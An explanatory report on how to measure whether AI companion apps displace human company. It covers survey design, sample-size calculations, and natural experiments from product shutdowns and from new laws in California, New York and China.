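People feel lonely when they get less human company than they want, and an AI companion can close that gap by reducing how much they want. Suppose Maya and Tom each want ten hours of company a week and get eight, so each is two hours short. After Maya gets a chatbot, she wants six hours of human company and gets six, so she is no longer short. Tom still wants ten hours but now gets only six, so he is four hours short.

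Their average gap is still two hours, so a loneliness survey would show no change, even though both spend a quarter less time with other people. If Tom then gets a chatbot too and also comes to want only six hours, the average gap falls to zero, and the survey would show less loneliness than before.

The better survey results might be accurate. If Maya and Tom are content, their relief is a real benefit, even though it came from software. But the survey can't show whether either of them could still find someone to drive them to hospital.

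The answer may also depend on when people fill in the survey, since chatting with an AI can relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it over a month. Other pastimes can do this too. Gault reports that in Gallup's youth survey, young people who scrolled through online content when lonely found it almost as helpful as others found seeing people in person, but young people with better in-person friendships felt lonely less often.

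A rise in loneliness among AI users would still be worth investigating, especially after the French trial. But a flat or falling figure wouldn't prove that their ties to other people are intact. Less contact wouldn't prove harm either, so researchers need to measure contact and loneliness in the same people.

### Proposals for tracking people's influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how common and how deep human–AI relationships are, as part of a wider set of economic, cultural and political measures. The political measures include how complicated laws have become, how much governments use AI in courts, policy and security, and whether voting and other democratic methods still affect what governments do. They also want early warnings of feedback loops, in which a loss of influence in one area speeds up losses in another, and suggest looking for these in, for example, AI's role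 in lobbying.

Some of these indicators would be hard to interpret. Laws can get longer for reasons unrelated to AI, and a court that uses AI to translate documents may serve people better. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need a way to distinguish AI that strengthens people from AI that displaces their influence, and that nobody knows where the tipping points are.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes people's agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). The scale is only conceptual, and researchers would have to decide which forms of influence matter before they could measure it. A single score could also hide that a few people held nearly all the influence.

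Neither proposal gives a ready-made measure of whether weaker friendships make people less able to organise. A simple survey question would help: "In the past year, did you try to get other people to join you in changing something, and did anyone join?" If people kept trying but fewer others joined, that would fit the worry about weaker ties. If people tried less often because AI had already solved the problem, for example by getting the landlord to fix the heating, the decline would not by itself suggest weaker ties.

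### Six measures to start with

Measuring a few indicators every year would be more useful than measuring a long list once. No one has tested whether the following six would give early warning, but they cover each stage from the product to the community.

1. The warmth of the most widely used AI systems, measured at every major release with fixed and secret prompts. Independent researchers could do this without company data, as long as they tested the products people actually use. It comes first because it can change before anybody's habits do.
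2. Minutes spent with AI for company, including the share of people who spend more than an hour a day. This needs company data on time and a survey question on purpose, since logs can't show why someone is talking about tomatoes. The share of heavy users matters because an average could hide a large change in a small group.
3. Whom people told about their last serious problem, and when someone last brought one to them. Both would need new questions in most surveys. They could detect displacement early, and the second would pick up losses among non-users.
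4. Invitations made, received and accepted in the past week, including dates. These would also need new questions. They might show that company is getting harder to find while people are still managing to replace it, and a fall in dates could give warning of fewer couples years before births changed.
5. Time with people from other households. The American Time Use Survey already measures this and has a baseline from 2003, but it needs a question about using AI for company. Surveys should ask about loneliness alongside it.
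6. Attendance at group meetings in the past month. Several surveys ask something similar, though often about a whole year, which is hard to remember. Groups may lose people before friendships suffer, and their decline affects members who never use AI.

This list leaves out births, marriages and trust because they change late and for many reasons besides AI relationships, and governments and long-running surveys will keep measuring them anyway. The case for leaving out help given is weaker, because it matters a great deal to whether people can rely on each other. But the need for help varies so much from month to month that a survey might need a very large sample to detect a change.

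The six measures could show benefits as well as harm. If people spent more minutes with AI but still confided in each other and accepted invitations as often as before, AI companions would probably be filling time that people used to spend alone. If people with few friends began to send more invitations after they started using an AI companion, it might be helping them practise socialising.

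## How soon could an effect of AI be told apart from older trends?

If researchers followed a few hundred AI companion users and similar non-users, they could detect a loss of ten minutes a day spent with other people within about a year. National surveys could miss the same loss for many years, because most people don't have an AI companion, so the average would hardly change. Showing that AI caused the decline would be harder. New laws and sudden product changes offer the best opportunities to show this, but researchers have so far used them mainly to study how upset users become.

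### How many people would a survey need?

Suppose 10% of people each lose 10 minutes of company a day to AI. The average across everyone then falls by 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute. To detect a fall between two years, a survey that interviews different people each year needs roughly this many people in each sample:

n = 2 × (2.8 × SD / change)²

SD is the standard deviation of daily socialising, which is large because one person's diary might cover a wedding and another's a day at home. The formula multiplies by 2 because both years' averages are uncertain. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. Using 1.96 limits the chance of finding a change when there is none to 5%, and adding 0.84 gives the survey an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

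If the standard deviation is 90 minutes, detecting a one-minute change would require a sample of about 127,000 people a year. The American Time Use Survey interviewed about 6,100 in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected to interview about 8,520 a year, but even at that rate 127,000 interviews would take 15 years.

The standard deviation of 90 minutes is an assumption, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't publish one in its yearly release. If the 30.4% of people who socialised on an average day had all done so for the average of 1.92 hours, the standard deviation would be 53 minutes, and 44,000 people a year would be enough. That is a minimum. Some people socialise for much longer than others, so the true standard deviation must be higher.

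Larger changes are much easier to detect, because the number of interviews needed falls with the square of the change. With 6,100 interviews a year, the survey could detect a fall of about 4.6 minutes. If AI reduced the average person's time in company by an additional minute each year, the total would pass that point in about five years. But the older decline of 0.6 minutes a year would remove another three minutes over the same period, and the survey couldn't separate the two.

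### Smaller studies could find it sooner

Researchers need far fewer people if they follow the same ones over time or focus on users. The table is based on the assumptions that the standard deviation for a single day is 90 minutes and that a quarter of the variance (the standard deviation squared) comes from lasting differences between people, with the rest coming from ordinary variation between days.

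| Study | What it could detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different people each year, one diary day each | A 1-minute fall in the average | 127,000 a year |
| The same people in both years, one diary day each year | A 1-minute fall in the average | 95,000 |
| The same people in both years, a week of diaries each year | A 1-minute fall in the average | 14,000 |
| Users and non-users, one diary day each | A 10-minute gap between the groups | 1,270 in each group |
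| Users and non-users followed for a year, with a week of diaries at each end | A 10-minute difference in how much their company changed | 270 in each group |

Following the same people in both years helps because lasting differences in how sociable they are cancel out. But one day is a poor guide to anyone's social life, so collecting a week of diaries makes a large difference. Concentrating on users helps even more, because their loss is ten times the average and the number of people needed therefore falls a hundredfold.

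The time use survey is almost big enough to compare users with non-users. A random sample of 7,100 people would include about 710 users, enough to detect a 10-minute gap if the survey asked about companionship.

Comparing users with non-users still doesn't measure what non-users lose, and it can't rule out reverse causation. People also drop out of these studies. The year-long study of Character.AI users lost nearly 63% of its participants. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 730 people per group to finish with 270.

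### What else was changing?

Even if the surveys showed a clear fall in time spent with other people after 2022, it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of the pandemic. Deseret News (2024) describes an analysis of the time use survey in which Americans spent 1 hour 39 minutes more a day at home in 2022 than in 2003. Working from home grew from 13% to 17% of work activity between 2003 and 2019, then reached 29% in 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while people were still settling into new habits. If they were gradually going out more as the pandemic faded, that could have hidden any reduction AI caused in their time with others.

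Housing and smartphones also make it harder to isolate the effect of AI relationships. High rents can keep a 25-year-old at her parents' house, where she has more family company but nowhere to host friends. AI can also change social life through work. Someone who loses a job to AI has more free time but no colleagues to eat lunch with, whether or not they have an AI companion.

Researchers can remove causes that affect everyone equally by comparing groups that use AI companions to different degrees, but older trends can also differ between those groups. If people aged 15 to 24 lost 6 minutes of daily socialising over three years while the average person lost 2, for example, older trends could explain part of the 4-minute difference. Pandey's figures imply that young people had already been losing 1.25 minutes a year over two decades, compared with 0.5 for the whole population. At that pace,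 the gap would have grown by 2.25 minutes anyway, which leaves 1.75 to explain. AI could account for the rest, since young people use it more for company, but so could rents or a shortage of first jobs, which also affect young people most.

Comparing regions worked well for television because it reached some places years before others, but ChatGPT became available in most countries almost at once. New state laws create some regional differences, and a survey of everyone in a state would include losses among non-users. However, these laws mostly cover minors, and national surveys interview few minors in any one state. About 12% of Americans live in California, so perhaps 700 of the 6,100 people interviewed in 2025 were Californians, and only a few dozen of those would have been aged 15 to 17.

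### When companies change or remove AI companions

A company can end thousands of AI relationships on the same day, whatever is happening in each user's life. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which companies removed, restricted or altered AI companions. For 19 of them, it analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. It used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa as controls for other events.

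After a typical disruption, the odds of a post showing signs of anxiety rose by about 10%, and of stress by about 6%. If 2% of posts had shown signs of anxiety before, about 2.2% would have afterwards. The odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5%, though that estimate was less certain. Signs of loneliness increased more when companies gave users no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations.

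These results measure distress and don't show whether users later saw more or less of their friends. They come from software that classified the language of people keen enough to post on a forum. The researchers mostly chose changes that had provoked visible complaints, so the average disruption may be less upsetting than those they studied.

Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 is one of the best-studied cases. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a Harvard Business School working paper which found that posts related to mental health on a Replika forum rose fivefold but remained rare, going from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. *AI Gossip* (2025) notes that the company later restored some of the features for paying users, so a study of long-term effects would have to separate users who got them back from those who didn't.

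OpenAI removed GPT-4o, a model many users were fond of, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. A study described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found stronger signs of loss after the Replika change than after the move to GPT-5. Because ChatGPT users could still talk to a newer model, GPT-4o's removal is a better test of losing a particular companion than of living without AI company. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that most earlier research on such losses dealt with dedicated companion apps and robots.

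Character.AI's limits on minors are closer to a test of losing access altogether. The company first restricted under-18s to two hours a day, then ended their open-ended chats on 25 November 2025. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how easily young people can sign up with a false age. If half of the minors got around the ban, its average effect would be half as large, and researchers would need four times as many people to detect it. No study seems to have measured yet whether the teenagers who lost access spent more time with friends.

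### Laws in California, New York and China

California's first law on companion chatbots took effect on 1 January 2026, and companies must report annually from July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law also requires a break reminder every three hours for users known to be minors, which seems unlikely to change many friendships.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stronger law on 10 September 2026, setting time limits on minors' use of chatbots. The same day, he signed a law against addictive social media features for under-16s. If Californian teenagers start going out more, either law could be the reason. Researchers could try to separate the two effects by studying 16- and 17-year-olds, who are covered only by the chatbot limits, although many of them have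 younger friends who are covered by both laws.

New York's law, signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits a dozen features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18, including flattery and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Companies will also have to check ages by several methods (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

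This makes New York a good place to study whether a less affectionate AI displaces less human contact. Researchers need to collect baseline data before the end of December. It may be difficult to find teenagers unaffected by the rules for comparison, because companies could apply the same rules everywhere, and laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on the same day.

The largest natural experiment is in China, whose rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that services must remind users after two hours of continuous use and warn them when it detects signs of dependence. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Doubao and Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, gave about ten days' notice before shutting down the characters that users had built. Doubao had roughly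 345 million monthly users and Qwen 166 million, though only some had built a character.

Many people who lost an AI companion looked for another. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, analysed 89 posts and more than 3,400 comments and replies on the Chinese social network RedNote. Some users moved their companions to other services, and some tried to rebuild them. The researchers didn't set out to estimate how many people did each.

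Smaller apps kept running, and Doubao's owner sent users to another of its products. Surveys of Chinese social life before and after July 2026 would therefore measure the effect of disrupting AI companion services, not of removing them. The rules also cover the whole country, so there is no unaffected region to use as a comparison.

### Taking AI away isn't the reverse of adopting it

Suppose a woman spends 10 hours a week with friends, and an AI companion reduces this to 8 over two years. Then the company shuts the companion down. She is upset and stays in, and a month later she is down to 7 hours. A study of that month alone would suggest that the AI had been adding an hour a week to her social life, when it had actually reduced it by two. A year later she might be back up to 9 hours but not 10, because one friend has found other company and her choir has closed.

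Losing an AI companion can affect people very differently from never having had one, partly because they may grieve the loss. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days when he disappeared. Children interviewed about a social media ban for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) expected a similar difference. One 13-year-old thought the ban would affect existing users more, but "if you didn't have it, you wouldn't really care".

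Studying children who never got access would avoid this problem, but it would be slow. Someone who was 12 when Character.AI closed open-ended chats to minors will turn 18 in about 2031, and much else will have changed by then. It would be quicker for a company to launch a new companion feature in randomly chosen towns six months before launching it in others. Researchers could then watch people take it up at their own pace.

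### Can ecology's warning signs help?

A lake can stay clear for years while fertiliser washes into it, then suddenly turn murky. Ecologists have looked for signs that such a tipping point is near, such as slower recovery. A lake close to the tipping point takes longer than a healthy one to return to normal after the same storm.

Attendance at a choir could behave the same way. Let r be the share of a disturbance that remains a week later. If snow keeps ten people away and r is 0.5, five are still missing the next week and two or three the week after. If r is 0.9, nine are missing the next week and about eight the week after. When r is high, new disturbances add to what remains of the old ones, so attendance swings more widely.

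If the weekly shocks have variance s², the variance of attendance, V, settles where V = r²V + s², so V = s² / (1 − r²). When r rises from 0.5 to 0.9, 1 / (1 − r²) rises from 1.33 to 5.26, so the variance roughly quadruples.

Yearly social surveys rarely have enough data for this test. The American Time Use Survey has 23 yearly averages from 2003 to 2025, about 11 in each half. Even if r had risen from 0.5 to 0.9 between the halves, the estimated rise would typically be only about 1.4 times its standard error, and researchers usually want it to be about twice. They would also have to choose how to remove the long decline and how to treat the pandemic, and either choice could change the result.

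Variance can also rise without any change in people's social lives. If a survey drops from 8,520 interviews to 6,100, the variance due to sampling rises by 40%.

Weekly attendance records from clubs and congregations would be more useful, since five years of them provide about 260 values. Some collapses would still come without warning, as in the earlier village hall example, where turnout stayed at exactly 15 until two people left. Wider swings in attendance may also result from a bad flu season, so they are a reason to look more closely at a group rather than a forecast of its collapse.

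### How much evidence is enough to act?

A late alarm can be harmful because some losses are hard to reverse. A club that has closed may not reopen, and someone who wanted children may run out of time. False alarms also do harm. Just Security reports that some of the Chinese users lost characters modelled on dead relatives, and if those characters were harmless, the users suffered needlessly.

A simple way to decide whether to act is to compare the expected losses from the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, C the loss from acting when it isn't, and L the loss from failing to act when it is. Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C / (C + L).

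If missing a real decline would be 19 times as bad as adding unnecessary survey questions, a 5% chance of harm is enough to justify the questions. If a needless ban on AI companions would be as bad as missing the decline, a ban makes sense only when the chance of harm is above 50%. These ratios are invented, but steps that are easy to take and reverse should generally need less evidence. This reasoning assumes that acting would prevent the harm, which a ban might not do if users moved to other apps.

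Governments and researchers should agree on thresholds before they see the results. With six independent measures, each tested once a year with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26% in a year and 79% over five years. Without agreed thresholds, people worried about AI and companies could each cite whichever measures supported their view. Requiring two measures to worsen in the same year would cut the yearly risk of a false alarm to about 3%, but some real declines would take longer to detect.

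A set of thresholds might look like this:

- If 5% of adults spend at least an hour a day with AI for company, fund a panel study that also questions their friends.
- If users in that study lose 10 minutes of company a day more than similar non-users, and a second study agrees, require companies to share usage data and test less engaging designs.
- If a natural experiment or a trial in whole communities shows that AI caused the loss, and that non-users lost company too, consider limits on design for everyone.
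- If two studies large enough to detect a 10-minute loss find none after three years, scale back the extra monitoring.

The exact numbers are debatable, and people who value AI companions highly would probably set them higher. That debate would be easier to have now, before anyone knows which side the results will support.
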